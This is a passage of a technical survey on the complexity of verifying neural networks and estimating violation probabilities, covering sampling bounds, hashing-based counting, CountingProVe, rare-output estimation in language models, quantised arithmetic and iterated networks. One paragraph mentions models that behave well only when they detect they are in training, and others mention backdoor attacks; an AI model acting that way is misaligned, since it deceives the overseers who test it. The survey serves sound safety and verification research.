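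Even with one input, however, computing the exact violating volume is #P-hard if the depth may grow. A deep network can extract $n$ binary digits from a single real input $z$, using a construction derived from the steep literals above. The function $h$ gives the leading digit, $2z-h(z)$ shifts the rest one place to the left, and the next layers repeat this. Feeding the digits to the CNF network makes the length of the violating set in $[0,1]$ encode the number of satisfying assignments up to rounding.

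Boetius and colleagues do not account for floating-point errors when PV adds up the probabilities of the boxes, so their proof covers the algorithm in exact arithmetic but not the numbers the program outputs. They note that one could extend the method to handle these errors.

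## Estimating the probability of a violation

Exact counting is #P-hard, but few safety decisions need the exact violation rate. How hard the rate is to estimate depends on the kind of error allowed. Let $p$ be the true violation probability for inputs drawn from a distribution $D$, and let $\hat p$ be the estimate. An additive guarantee limits the difference between them, for example $|\hat p-p|\le0.01$, while a multiplicative guarantee limits their ratio, for example $p/1.1\le\hat p\le1.1\,p$. Both usually allow a small probability that the algorithm's random choices produce an estimate outside the limit.

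| Required accuracy on 0/1 inputs | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Exact | #P-hard |
| Within a factor of 1.1 | NP-hard, but possible in polynomial time with an NP oracle and random bits |
| Within 0.01, with 99.9% confidence | About 38,000 runs of the network |

### Additive error

To estimate $p$ by sampling, draw $N$ independent inputs from $D$, run the network on each, and let $\hat p$ be the share that violate the specification. Let $X$ be 1 for a violating input and 0 otherwise. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity with mean $\mu$ reaches a value $a$ with probability at most $\mu/a$. Applying it to $e^{\lambda N(\hat p-p)}$ for any $\lambda>0$ gives

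$$\Pr[\hat p-p\ge\varepsilon]\ \le\ e^{-\lambda N\varepsilon}\left(\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda(X-p)}\right)^N\ \le\ e^{-\lambda N\varepsilon+N\lambda^2/8}.$$

The second step is Hoeffding's lemma, which applies to any variable confined to an interval of length 1. The choice $\lambda=4\varepsilon$ makes the bound smallest, at $e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. Underestimates obey the same bound, so the chance of an error of $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. This is at most $\delta$ when

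$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.001$, the formula gives $7.601/0.0002$, or about 38,005 samples. This number doesn't depend on how many nodes or inputs the network has, although each sample takes longer to run on a larger network. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many samples.

This is consistent with the PP-completeness of deciding whether more than half of the inputs violate a specification. With $n$ binary inputs, the violation rate can exceed ½ by as little as $2^{-n}$, and detecting such a small excess by sampling would take about $4^n$ runs.

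### What zero failures prove

An estimate with an additive error of 0.01 cannot distinguish a violation rate of one in a thousand from one in a billion. When violations are rare, a tester usually sees none. If the true rate is $p$, $N$ tests all pass with probability $(1-p)^N\le e^{-pN}$, which falls below 5 percent once $p$ exceeds $\ln 20/N\approx3/N$. If all $N$ tests pass, the tester can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most $3/N$.

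Bounding the probability of a violation below one in a billion with 95 percent confidence takes about three billion tests without a failure, or 6.9 billion for 99.9 percent confidence. If one of $N$ tests fails, the 95 percent bound rises from $3/N$ to about $4.7/N$. A system with a failure rate of one in a billion will still fail about ten times in ten billion inputs.

"95 percent confidence" means that if the rate were above the bound, at most 5 percent of such test series would contain no violations. It does not mean that this network has a 95 percent chance of meeting the bound. If a developer repairs the network after a failure, the calculation applies only to tests on fresh inputs, because the repair depended on the old ones.

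Measuring a small rate takes even more samples than bounding it. The relative standard error of $\hat p$ is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$, so measuring a rate of one in a billion to within 10 percent takes about $10^{11}$ samples.

### Multiplicative error is NP-hard

Suppose an algorithm always returns an estimate within a factor $\alpha$ of $p$. As with Lipschitz constants, it must then return 0 exactly when $p = 0$. In the proof that counting is #P-complete, the violating 0/1 inputs of the CNF network are the satisfying assignments of $\varphi$, so the algorithm decides 3-SAT however large $\alpha$ is. If the algorithm is randomised and rarely errs, every problem in NP has a randomised polynomial-time algorithm, which most theorists also doubt.

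Estimating the violation rate remains hard even when the rate is guaranteed to be nonzero, as a short derivation shows. The construction adds to the variables of $\varphi$ a binary input $s$ and $r$ binary inputs that matter only when $s=1$. When $s=0$, an input violates the specification exactly when it satisfies $\varphi$. When $s=1$, only the all-ones input does. If $\varphi$ has $k$ satisfying assignments, the number of violating inputs is $1+k\,2^r$. This is never zero, but approximating it within a factor of $2^{r/2}$ still decides whether $\varphi$ is satisfiable.

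Some #P-hard counts are still easy to approximate. Morris and Sinclair showed in 1999 that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can approximate knapsack counts, which arise for networks without hidden layers, within any factor $1+\varepsilon$. For real inputs, Dyer, Frieze and Kannan had already given a similar algorithm for the volume of convex bodies, such as the polytope of violating inputs inside one linear region. A network with hidden layers can have exponentially many regions, and just finding one that contains a violation is NP-hard.

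### Approximate counting by hashing

Stockmeyer's 1983 work led to the result that a randomised algorithm with an NP oracle can approximate any #P function within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, in time polynomial in the input size and $1/\varepsilon$.

The method uses the same random parity constraints as the proof of Toda's theorem, with a coin flip choosing between odd and even for each random subset of the input bits. Any given input passes with probability ½, and two different inputs pass independently of each other. Let $S$ be the set of violating inputs. After $j$ constraints, $|S|/2^j$ of them survive on average, so the number of constraints needed to eliminate them all reveals the size of $S$:

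1. Ask the oracle whether any violating input exists. If not, return 0.
2. For $j=1,2,\dots,n+2$, draw $j$ random constraints and ask whether any violating input satisfies all of them. Repeat with fresh constraints and take the majority answer.
3. Find the first $j$ for which the majority answer is "no", and return $2^j$.

If $2^j\ge4|S|$, the average number of survivors is at most ¼, so the oracle answers "yes" with probability at most ¼. If $2^j\le|S|/4$, the average is at least 4. Because elements survive pairwise independently, the variance of the number of survivors is at most this average, so by Chebyshev's inequality the oracle answers "no" with probability at most ¼. Repetition makes both errors very rare, so the returned value lies between $|S|/4$ and $8|S|$ with high probability.

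The estimate can be sharpened by placing $q$ copies of the network side by side and counting the $|S|^q$ combinations in which every copy receives a violating input. If that count is estimated within a factor of 8, the $q$-th root of the estimate is within a factor of $8^{1/q}$ of $|S|$. For a factor of 1.1, 22 copies are enough.

In the earlier two-variable example, the violating inputs are (0, 1) and (1, 1). Each constraint combines one of the four subsets of the two bits with one of the two parities, so there are eight equally likely constraints. Four of them leave one violating input, two leave both and two leave none, so an average of one violating input remains, half of the original count.

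A verifier for 0/1 inputs can serve as the oracle, because ReLU networks can compute parities. For two bits $a$ and $b$, the expression $a+b-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise, and applying it repeatedly gives the parity of larger subsets. For 8-bit images, each pixel becomes eight binary inputs.

Exact counting is much harder than approximate counting. A randomised polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle can decide only problems in the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. If such an algorithm could count exactly, the whole hierarchy would collapse to that level by Toda's theorem. The copying step cannot make the estimate exact, because distinguishing a count near $2^{n-1}$ from its neighbours requires a relative error of about $2^{-n}$ and therefore exponentially many copies.

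### NPAQ and its successors

Baluta, Shen and colleagues applied hashing to neural networks in their 2019 tool NPAQ. It handles binarized networks, in which weights and hidden values are all 1 or −1, so a CNF formula can describe the whole network. NPAQ translates the network and the property into a formula with one solution for each input that satisfies the property, then passes it to an approximate counter. The counter hashes the solutions by adding parity constraints until few enough solutions remain to list, then multiplies their number by $2^j$, where $j$ is the number of constraints added. The developers used NPAQ to measure robustness, bias and the success of backdoor attacks.

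Marzari and colleagues point out that binarizing an ordinary network generally changes which inputs violate a property, so NPAQ's counts do not apply to the original network. BDD4BNN (2021) represents a binarized network as a decision diagram, which makes counting easy once the diagram is built. PROVERO (2021), from Baluta's group, samples inputs to test whether a violation rate is below one threshold or above a slightly higher one, and it works for networks of any size. For ReLU networks, the branch-and-bound tool PV computes guaranteed bounds on the violation rate, while CountingProVe computes bounds that hold with a chosen confidence.

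### CountingProVe

CountingProVe, from Marzari and colleagues, computes a lower bound on the violation rate by counting exactly in a small, randomly chosen part of the input region. One round has four steps:

1. Sample violating inputs in the current box, which at first is the whole region.
2. Cut the box at the median of these inputs along one coordinate, so that about half of the violations lie on each side. Keep one side by a fair coin flip.
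3. After $s$ such cuts, count the violating inputs in the remaining box exactly.
4. Multiply this count by $2^{s-\beta}$, where $\beta>0$ is a small tolerance, and divide by the number of inputs in the whole region.

The tool runs $t$ rounds and reports the smallest result. Each violating input stays in the box with probability exactly $2^{-s}$, wherever the cuts fall. The average result of a round is therefore $2^{-\beta}$ times the true rate, and by Markov's inequality a round overestimates the rate with probability at most $2^{-\beta}$. The smallest result is too high only if all $t$ rounds overestimate, which has probability at most $2^{-\beta t}$. Marzari and colleagues chose $\beta=0.02$ and $t=350$, so this probability is at most $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8 percent.

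To get an upper bound, the tool applies the same method to the safe inputs and subtracts the result from 1. The paper claims the same confidence for the two bounds together as for each alone. But either bound can fail, so the argument supports only 98.4 percent confidence in the interval, slightly less than the 99 percent in the paper's tables.

| Network | Exact rate | Interval | Time for interval |
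|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, first network | 20.78% | 19.7–22.6% | 42 min |
| 2 inputs, second network | 55.22% | 54.13–57.5% | 34 min |
| 5 inputs | not finished in 24 h | 8.42–13.2% | 122 min |
| 10 inputs | not finished in 24 h | 74.25–77.23% | 300 min |
| ACAS Xu 2_7 | not finished in 24 h | 2.35–5.22% | 240 min |

For the 34 ACAS Xu networks that Marzari and colleagues list as violating the "clear of conflict" property, the intervals averaged 2.83 percentage points in width and took about four hours each to compute. The lower bound was 0 for two of these networks, so the tool did not establish that either one violates the property. A separate check in the same paper, using the verifier α,β-CROWN, found that one of the two, network 3_3, satisfies the property, which suggests that it should not be on the list.

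The bounds are valid even if the cuts are poor, but they are not guaranteed to be tight. On the second two-input network, setting $\beta=1.5$ and $t=5$ reduced the time from 34 minutes to 32 seconds at the same nominal confidence, but widened the interval to 19.39–84.35 percent.

The tool is also unsuitable for showing that violations are rare. On another ACAS Xu property, which all 45 networks satisfy, its upper bounds on the violation rate were between 2.26 and 2.88 percent for the five networks reported. The tolerance accounts for about half of these bounds, since multiplying a safe rate of 100 percent by $2^{-0.02}$ gives 98.6 percent, which leaves 1.4 percent for violations.

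Marzari and colleagues compare CountingProVe with exact counting but not with plain sampling, which does better. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 12,000 random inputs give an interval 2.83 percentage points wide with 98.4 percent confidence, and running a network with 300 ReLUs on that many inputs takes less than a second. In the ACAS Xu experiments, CountingProVe used 3 million samples for a single median.

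### Rare outputs of language models

Plain sampling takes too much computation when the violation rate is far below one in a million. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests estimates that need less computation on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with one, two or four layers. The task was to estimate the probability that a given token (a word or piece of a word) gets the highest score as the next token. The inputs were strings of 21 to 34 tokens, drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as English words or fragments of Python code.

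Wu and Hilton ran each model on $2^{32}$ random inputs per distribution to get reference values, then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method could run the model only $2^{16}$ (65,536) times, so plain sampling would almost always return zero.

Two of their four methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the rare event more likely and corrects for this with weights:

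$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[\text{event}]=\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[\text{event}]\right].$$

Suppose that a network fails exactly when 30 fair random bits are all 1, which has probability $2^{-30}$. If we instead sample from a distribution $q$ that makes each bit 1 with probability 0.9, about 4 percent of samples fail, and 2,000 samples give a relative standard error of about 10 percent. Plain sampling would need about $10^{11}$ samples for the same accuracy. But this method requires finding a suitable $q$, which Wu and Hilton do using the gradient of the target token's score. If none of the samples from $q$ fail, the estimate is zero.

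The other two methods do not need to find any input that produces the target. Quadratic Logit Decomposition records the model's last internal activations on $n$ inputs and splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent, combines every first part with every second part, and counts how many of the $n^2$ combinations produce the target. The simplest method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

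Importance sampling gave the best results, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition. The normal fit barely beat the best constant guess. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the reference probabilities, partly because many estimates were zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), Parulekar and Liu object that a user would not have the reference probabilities, and they propose a scoring rule that stays finite when an estimate is zero.

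They also test multilevel splitting, which writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. For example, if one in ten samples reaches a first score threshold, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on, nine such steps give $10^{-9}$. Their version moves through internal activations instead of input strings. On the same models and distributions, it was less biased than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which overestimated the probabilities of the rarest events, but its errors varied more from token to token. Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better when the scoring rule punished underestimates heavily.

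The reference probabilities are themselves uncertain. An event with probability $10^{-9}$ occurs only about four times in $2^{32}$ samples, which gives a relative standard error of 48 percent. Parulekar and Liu state that their estimates are not certified bounds. The activations their method finds may not correspond to any actual input, and the fitted distribution may be wrong in the tail that the estimate depends on.

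In these experiments, the input is random and determines the output. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead fixes the prompt and estimates how often a model that samples its answers gives a harmful one. The method adds a vector to the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweights the results by importance sampling.

We can sometimes estimate the probability of a violation sensibly without searching for one. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit scrambled summary. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random gives a probability of about $2^{-256}$. This estimate has no multiplicative guarantee, because a finite set of inputs may contain none with that hash, in which case the true probability is zero.

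### Estimates without running the network

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to predict AI behaviour from a network's internals, has pursued this idea for estimating a network's average output. Its post *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which an output occurs only if three independent conditions hold. Estimating the output's probability directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples, but estimating each condition's probability separately and multiplying the results takes about 3 million.

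*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) studies ReLU networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Its algorithm uses the weights to compute an approximate distribution of the node values, layer by layer. For example, if a weighted sum has a standard normal distribution, its ReLU has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.40$, which can be computed without sampling. Besides means and covariances, which completely describe a normal distribution, the algorithm tracks higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from normal.

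For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error $\varepsilon$, the best version of the algorithm provably takes time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$ for networks of width $n$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while the experiments use ReLU. At width 256, the algorithm needed about 1,000 times less arithmetic than sampling for the same error with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The implementations often run slower than sampling, despite doing less arithmetic.

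The algorithm's advantage over sampling was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeds 3, and compared their algorithm with drawing 5,695 samples, which took about as much computation. For probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/5,695, the algorithm's relative error was under 30 percent, while sampling was less accurate than guessing zero.

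These results are consistent with the NP-hardness of multiplicative approximation because the theorem bounds an average error over random weights, and a random draw will almost never produce anything like a CNF network. Training also moves weights away from random values. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that particular higher-order deviations can become important in trained networks, and that the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track. Another post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, lists real-world input distributions, which are often known only through examples, as another gap.

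### Adversaries and changing distributions

The violation probability $p$ is defined for inputs drawn from $D$, so its usefulness depends on how closely $D$ matches the inputs the network will receive. If no input is more than $c$ times as likely in use as under $D$, the violation probability in use is at most $c\,p$. But $c$ can be very large when the probabilities of many parts of an input each change slightly. If each of 30 independent tokens can become twice as likely, $c$ is $2^{30}$, or about a billion, and a bound of one in a billion under $D$ then guarantees nothing about the violation probability in use.

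A single rate also doesn't show where the violations are. Corsi and colleagues trained thousands of agents for a grid game and for robot navigation, and found that violating inputs can be concentrated in small regions that ordinary testing is unlikely to reach. The few violating inputs still had a large effect on safety. A robot's own movements determine what it observes next, so it may encounter inputs from such a region far more often than they appear in a uniform sample.

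For models that behave well only when they detect that they are in training, Wu and Hilton propose choosing a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model could receive in deployment. On such a distribution, a catastrophic input might have a probability of $10^{-100}$, so an estimate is informative only if it is accurate at that scale.

An attacker who can choose any allowed input needs only one violation, however rare. If the input set is finite and every input has positive probability, only a violation probability of exactly zero rules out a successful attack, and deciding whether it is zero is coNP-complete. For real inputs, an attack may be possible even when the probability is zero, because the violating inputs may be isolated points with no volume.

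## Number formats, smooth activations and repeated computation

The results so far mostly assume exact arithmetic, ReLU nodes and a single pass through the network. Reachability has only one quantifier, but changing any of these assumptions can make it harder:

| Change to the model | Complexity of reachability |
|---|---|
| Fixed-point numbers of exponential length, with specifications on their bits | PSPACE-complete |
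| Nodes that square their input | $\exists\mathbb R$-complete |
| Exact sigmoid nodes | no known algorithm |
| Outputs fed back as inputs without a time limit | undecidable |

### Rounded arithmetic

Hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, called its width, and rounds after each operation. Quantised networks often use only 4 to 8 bits per number to save memory and energy. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) describes a node in such a network, which computes the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, shifts the result right by a given number of bits, drops the remainder, and limits the value to between a minimum and a maximum.

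A proof about a network that uses exact arithmetic may not hold once a computer rounds the numbers. For example, halving and then doubling a number changes nothing in exact arithmetic, but it turns 3 into 2 if the computer rounds each result down to a whole number. Jia and Rinard, cited by Henzinger and colleagues, found adversarial inputs for the floating-point version of a network whose exact version had passed verification.

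Rounding alone does not raise the complexity class. If numbers are short, an input is a short certificate, and a checker can run the rounded network on it. The class depends on two further choices:

- **The specification language.** Linear specifications are the inequalities used so far. Bit-vector specifications treat a number as a row of bits, apply "and", "or" and "not" in every position, and test the results for equality. They can require a number to be even, which no set of linear inequalities can do.
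- **The notation for the width.** In unary, the description of the width is as long as the numbers themselves. In binary, 21 digits are enough to describe a format with more than a million bits.

### Quantifiers inside a long number

Henzinger and colleagues prove that verification is PSPACE-hard when specifications are bit-vector formulas and bit widths are written in binary. They reduce from the standard PSPACE-complete problem of deciding whether a Boolean statement with any number of alternating quantifiers is true.

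Take the statement "for all $x$ there is a $y$ such that for all $z$: ($x$ or $y$) and (not $x$ or not $y$ or $z$)". The reduction gives each variable a four-bit number, with one bit for each choice of $x$ and $z$:

| | $x=0,z=0$ | $x=1,z=0$ | $x=0,z=1$ | $x=1,z=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for $x$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number for $z$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Number for $y$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Value of the formula | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

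The network produces the numbers for $x$ and $z$ as constants and takes the number for $y$ from an input. Since $y$ may depend on $x$ but not on $z$, the network uses only the first two bits of this input and repeats them. The specification evaluates the formula in all four positions at once and requires every result to be 1. An input that meets the specification exists exactly when the statement is true.

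With $k$ universal variables, the numbers have $2^k$ bits. The network is still small because adding a shifted copy of a number doubles the length of its repeated pattern, so about $k$ additions fill the whole number. Some shift lengths in the printed proof are wrong (e.g. $2^{2u}$ where the construction needs $2^{u+1}$) but are easy to correct.

### Where the hardness comes from

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, classify the variants:

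| Weights and number format | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already stored in the format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rational weights, fixed-point format, width in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights, floating-point format with a fixed exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights, any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |

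NEXP is defined like NP, except that certificates can be exponentially long and checking them can take exponential time. In the first row, each stored weight takes up the full width of the number format, which has the same effect as writing the width in unary.

The reduction behind the extra hardness needs the network, the specification language and a width written in binary. A bit-vector formula treats every position separately, and the network's shifts connect distant positions. With the width in unary, the problem stays in NP for the same network and specification language. Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra hardness to the network, because deciding whether a bit-vector formula alone has a solution is only NP-complete, while Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the specification language.

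When bit widths are written in binary, it is less certain that linear specifications are easier, because the proof of membership in NP assumes that rounding the weights to the format takes polynomial time. Writing 1/3 in a format with $2^n$ bits takes exponential time, so the proof does not cover such formats.

The hardness result must also be adjusted for rational weights. A shift by $2^k$ bits corresponds to the weight $2^{-2^k}$, which is too long to write down as a fraction. A different reduction, derived here for formats that round down, avoids such weights. A few long inputs list the successive configurations of a machine with polynomial memory, with one input for each bit of a cell. If each configuration has $p$ cells, nodes with weights $2^{-p}$, $2^{-p-1}$ and $2^{-p+1}$ shift this list by about one configuration, so the specification can compare every cell with its neighbours one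 step earlier. Constants fix the first configuration and require the last one to be accepting.

For the upper bound, Alsmann and colleagues build an automaton that reads all the numbers in parallel, one bit position at a time, and stores only a position counter, carries and an activation pattern. It has exponentially many states, but searching them takes only polynomial memory. This works directly for weights with few binary digits. The binary expansion of a weight such as 1/3 fills all the digits the format allows, so each bit of a product depends on very many input bits, and the published proof is not careful enough for this case.

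The automaton must align two floating-point numbers with different exponents before adding them, which can require storing exponentially many bits. Fixing the exponent width limits how far a number must be shifted to align it. It is not known whether the general floating-point problem is in PSPACE.

The verification problem for 6-bit networks is in NP, so PSPACE-hardness does not explain why they are difficult to verify, although Henzinger and colleagues suggest that it does. Their experiments used a 6-bit MNIST network with 52,650 parameters. At the largest perturbation size tested, their method solved 55.7 percent of the robustness queries, compared with 1 percent for the best earlier configuration. Most of the gain came from bounding each node's value in advance and removing cases that could not occur.

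### Squaring and other polynomials

As with uncertain weights, the class $\exists\mathbb R$ appears when a network can multiply unknowns. A node that squares its input makes this possible even with fixed weights, because

$$xy=\tfrac12\big((x+y)^2-x^2-y^2\big),\qquad x=\tfrac14\big((x+1)^2-(x-1)^2\big).$$

Reachability is $\exists\mathbb R$-hard even with one hidden layer of squaring nodes. Deciding whether a system of quadratic equations has a real solution is $\exists\mathbb R$-complete, and the two identities turn each equation into a linear constraint on an output node. For example, $xy+x=1$ takes five squaring nodes. Reachability is also in $\exists\mathbb R$, by the same argument as for uncertain weights.

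The same is true of every fixed polynomial activation of degree 2 or more with rational coefficients, because subtracting shifted copies lowers the degree. For cubing nodes,

$$t^2=\tfrac16\big((t+1)^3-(t-1)^3-2\big),\qquad t=\tfrac16\big((t+1)^3-2t^3+(t-1)^3\big).$$

Schaefer and Cardinal list reachability as $\exists\mathbb R$-hard for many common nonlinear activations, citing a 2023 paper by Wurm. ReLU is also nonlinear, but its graph consists of two straight pieces, which keeps reachability in NP.

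Squares in a specification do not always have this effect. The search for a violation of Euclidean robustness around one input of a ReLU network stays in NP, as it does for the Euclidean robustness radius, although Wurm suggested in 2024 that replacing the maximum norm by most other norms moves robustness problems from the level of NP to that of $\exists\mathbb R$.

### Exact sigmoid networks

The sigmoid function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ raises a more basic problem because its values at nonzero rational inputs are irrational. Wurm points out that it may be impossible to determine even which output of a sigmoid network is largest on a given input. Computing more digits eventually shows which of two unequal outputs is larger, but it can never show that two outputs are equal.

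Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparisons and quantifiers. Since the 1950s it has been an open question whether this remains true when the exponential function is added. The condition $y=\sigma(x)$ is equivalent to $(e^x+1)\,y=e^x$, so an algorithm that decides statements with the exponential function would also decide reachability for sigmoid networks. *Verisig* (2018) notes that such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

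Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, prove a converse for networks that may use four activations: ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and $\tau(t)=\ln(\mathrm{ReLU}(t)+1)$. An algorithm that verifies all such networks would settle Tarski's problem. The main step recovers the logarithm for $0<x<1$:

$$\ln x=\sigma^{-1}(x)-2\tanh^{-1}(x)+\tau(x).$$

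At $x=\tfrac12$, the three terms 0, −1.099 and 0.405 sum to $\ln\tfrac12\approx-0.693$. A specification can express the inverse functions by requiring a node's output to equal $x$ and using the node's input. For positive numbers, logarithms then turn products into sums, since $ab=c$ means $\ln a+\ln b=\ln c$.

The proof needs the unusual activation $\tau$. Without it, Isac and colleagues show only that verifying ordinary sigmoid networks is decidable if Tarski's problem is, so verification might be decidable even if Tarski's problem is not. Nobody has proved sigmoid verification undecidable. For training, Hankala, Hannula and colleagues (2023) showed in *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* that the problem is decidable for sigmoid networks exactly when the existential part of Tarski's problem is decidable, and that it is undecidable for networks with sine activations.

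Sine is worse because it can restrict a variable to whole numbers. In a network with squaring and sine nodes, the constraints $3\le p\le4$ and $\sin p=0$ force $p=\pi$, and $\sin(px)=0$ then forces $x$ to be a whole number. An algorithm for reachability could therefore decide whether a given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, which no algorithm can do in general.

### Allowing a small error

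These obstacles depend on requiring exact answers. Suppose a verifier only has to distinguish the case where some allowed input gives an output of at least $c$ from the case where every allowed output is below $c-\delta$. If neither case holds, either answer is acceptable. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that a version of reachability with such a tolerance is NP-complete for activations with a bounded rate of change, including the sigmoid. On a bounded input region, rounding an input to polynomially many digits changes the output by less than the tolerance, so the rounded input can serve as a certificate.

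The CNF network can be adapted to show that the problem remains NP-hard for sigmoid networks. Give the literals and clauses the values

$$\alpha_a=\sigma\big(40(z_a-\tfrac34)\big),\qquad \alpha_{\neg a}=\sigma\big(40(\tfrac14-z_a)\big),\qquad \gamma_C=\sigma\big(40(s_C-\tfrac12)\big),$$

where $s_C$ is again the sum of the clause's literal values. If rounding the inputs leaves a clause false, each of its literals has a value below 0.00005, and the clause contributes almost nothing. For up to a million clauses, the largest output is above $m-0.01$ if the formula is satisfiable and below $m-0.99$ if it is not. Larger formulas need a factor that grows with the logarithm of $m$.

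### Repeating a network

A controller applies the same network repeatedly. In the simplest model, each output becomes the next input, so $x_{t+1}=N(x_t)$. The verification problem is to decide whether some allowed starting point ever leads into a target region. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in the 1990s that networks applied repeatedly can simulate a Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape.

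Their encoding stores a string of bits in one number by writing 0 as the base-4 digit 1 and 1 as the digit 3. The string 101 becomes $\tfrac34+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac3{64}=\tfrac{55}{64}$. The gap between the two digits lets ReLU nodes read the first bit and remove it:

$$b=\mathrm{ReLU}(4x-2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(4x-3),\qquad x'=4x-1-2b.$$

For $x=\tfrac{55}{64}$, this gives $b=1$ and $x'=\tfrac7{16}$, the code for 01. The map $x\mapsto(x+1+2b)/4$ adds the bit $b$ at the front. Two such numbers hold the parts of the tape on either side of the machine's current position. Whether a Turing machine ever stops is undecidable, so whether a repeatedly applied ReLU network ever reaches a region is undecidable too, even from a single starting point.

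Verification usually starts from a region such as a box, which also contains numbers with the invalid digits 0 and 2. The simulation could behave arbitrarily on these numbers, and any continuous function that maps every point of a box to a valid code is constant. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) therefore adds a coordinate that starts at 0, becomes positive when the simulation reads an invalid digit, and never decreases. The target region requires this coordinate to be 0, so invalid starting points cannot cause a false "yes".

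Their networks have four inputs and outputs and at most four nodes in each hidden layer. The complexity depends on the time limit:

| Limit on the number of repetitions | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Written in unary | NP-complete |
| Written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| None | RE-complete, so undecidable |

RE contains the problems for which a program can confirm every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". The upper bounds follow from joining copies of the network into one deep network. If the limit on the number of steps is written in unary, this deep network has polynomial size, and ordinary reachability applies. If the limit is written in binary, the deep network and its activation patterns have exponential size. Without a limit, a program can test one step, then two, and so on. To show hardness in the binary case, one can encode an exponentially long certificate in the digits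 of the starting point and have the simulated machine check it.

The results in the last two rows do not depend on unproved assumptions. NP is provably smaller than NEXP, so reachability with a time limit written in binary is outside NP.

Bournez and colleagues use three nodes per layer when all starting points are valid codes. They report that verification takes polynomial time at width 1 and leave width 2 open. They state that verification with a tolerance is NP-complete at width 6 for smooth activations such as tanh. That proof needs a constant gap between "yes" and "no" instances. The extra coordinate alone does not provide this gap, because it can be arbitrarily small when a digit is only slightly outside the valid range. The sigmoid version of the CNF network has such a gap, but the network is not narrow.

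Undecidability also requires unlimited precision. Double-precision numbers have 53 significant bits, enough for only 26 base-4 digits of tape. In any finite format, the network has finitely many states, so it must eventually repeat one. If the format's width is written in unary, a program can try every starting point and stop each run after as many steps as there are states. This needs only polynomial memory. Conversely, a network with one value per memory bit can simulate any machine with polynomial memory. By this derivation, the problem without a time limit is PSPACE-complete for finite formats.

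The simulation also multiplies small differences by 4 whenever it removes a digit. Bournez and colleagues expect bounded-time reachability to become easier if the network never increases distances, but they have not proved it. If every step at least halves distances, all runs approach the same fixed point, and after 20 steps from the unit cube they are within $2^{-20}$ of it in the maximum norm. If the fixed point lies inside the target region, the answer is "yes", and if it lies outside, only finitely many steps need checking. This argument fails only when the fixed point lies on the region's boundary.

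## What worst-case hardness says about trained networks

A completeness theorem concerns algorithms that must handle every instance of a problem. If P ≠ NP, no program can decide correctly and in polynomial time, for every ReLU network and every specification, whether all outputs are safe. For one particular network and specification, however, the right answer is either "yes" or "no", so some very short program prints it, even if nobody knows which one. The theorem also does not rule out fast methods that sometimes answer "unknown", or exact methods that are fast on all the networks a certain training procedure produces.

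Whether trained networks are hard to verify is therefore a separate question. Results on random noise and on cryptographic backdoors suggest that the difficulty isn't confined to artificial cases. However, algorithms for networks with few inputs and the record of current verifiers suggest that trained networks can be easier to verify than the worst case.

### Random noise in the weights

Some problems are hard only on instances that depend on exact numerical coincidences. Spielman and Teng introduced smoothed analysis in 2004 to explain why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice although it takes exponential time in the worst case. In this analysis, an adversary chooses the instance, small random noise changes every number in it, and the analyst averages the running time over the noise.

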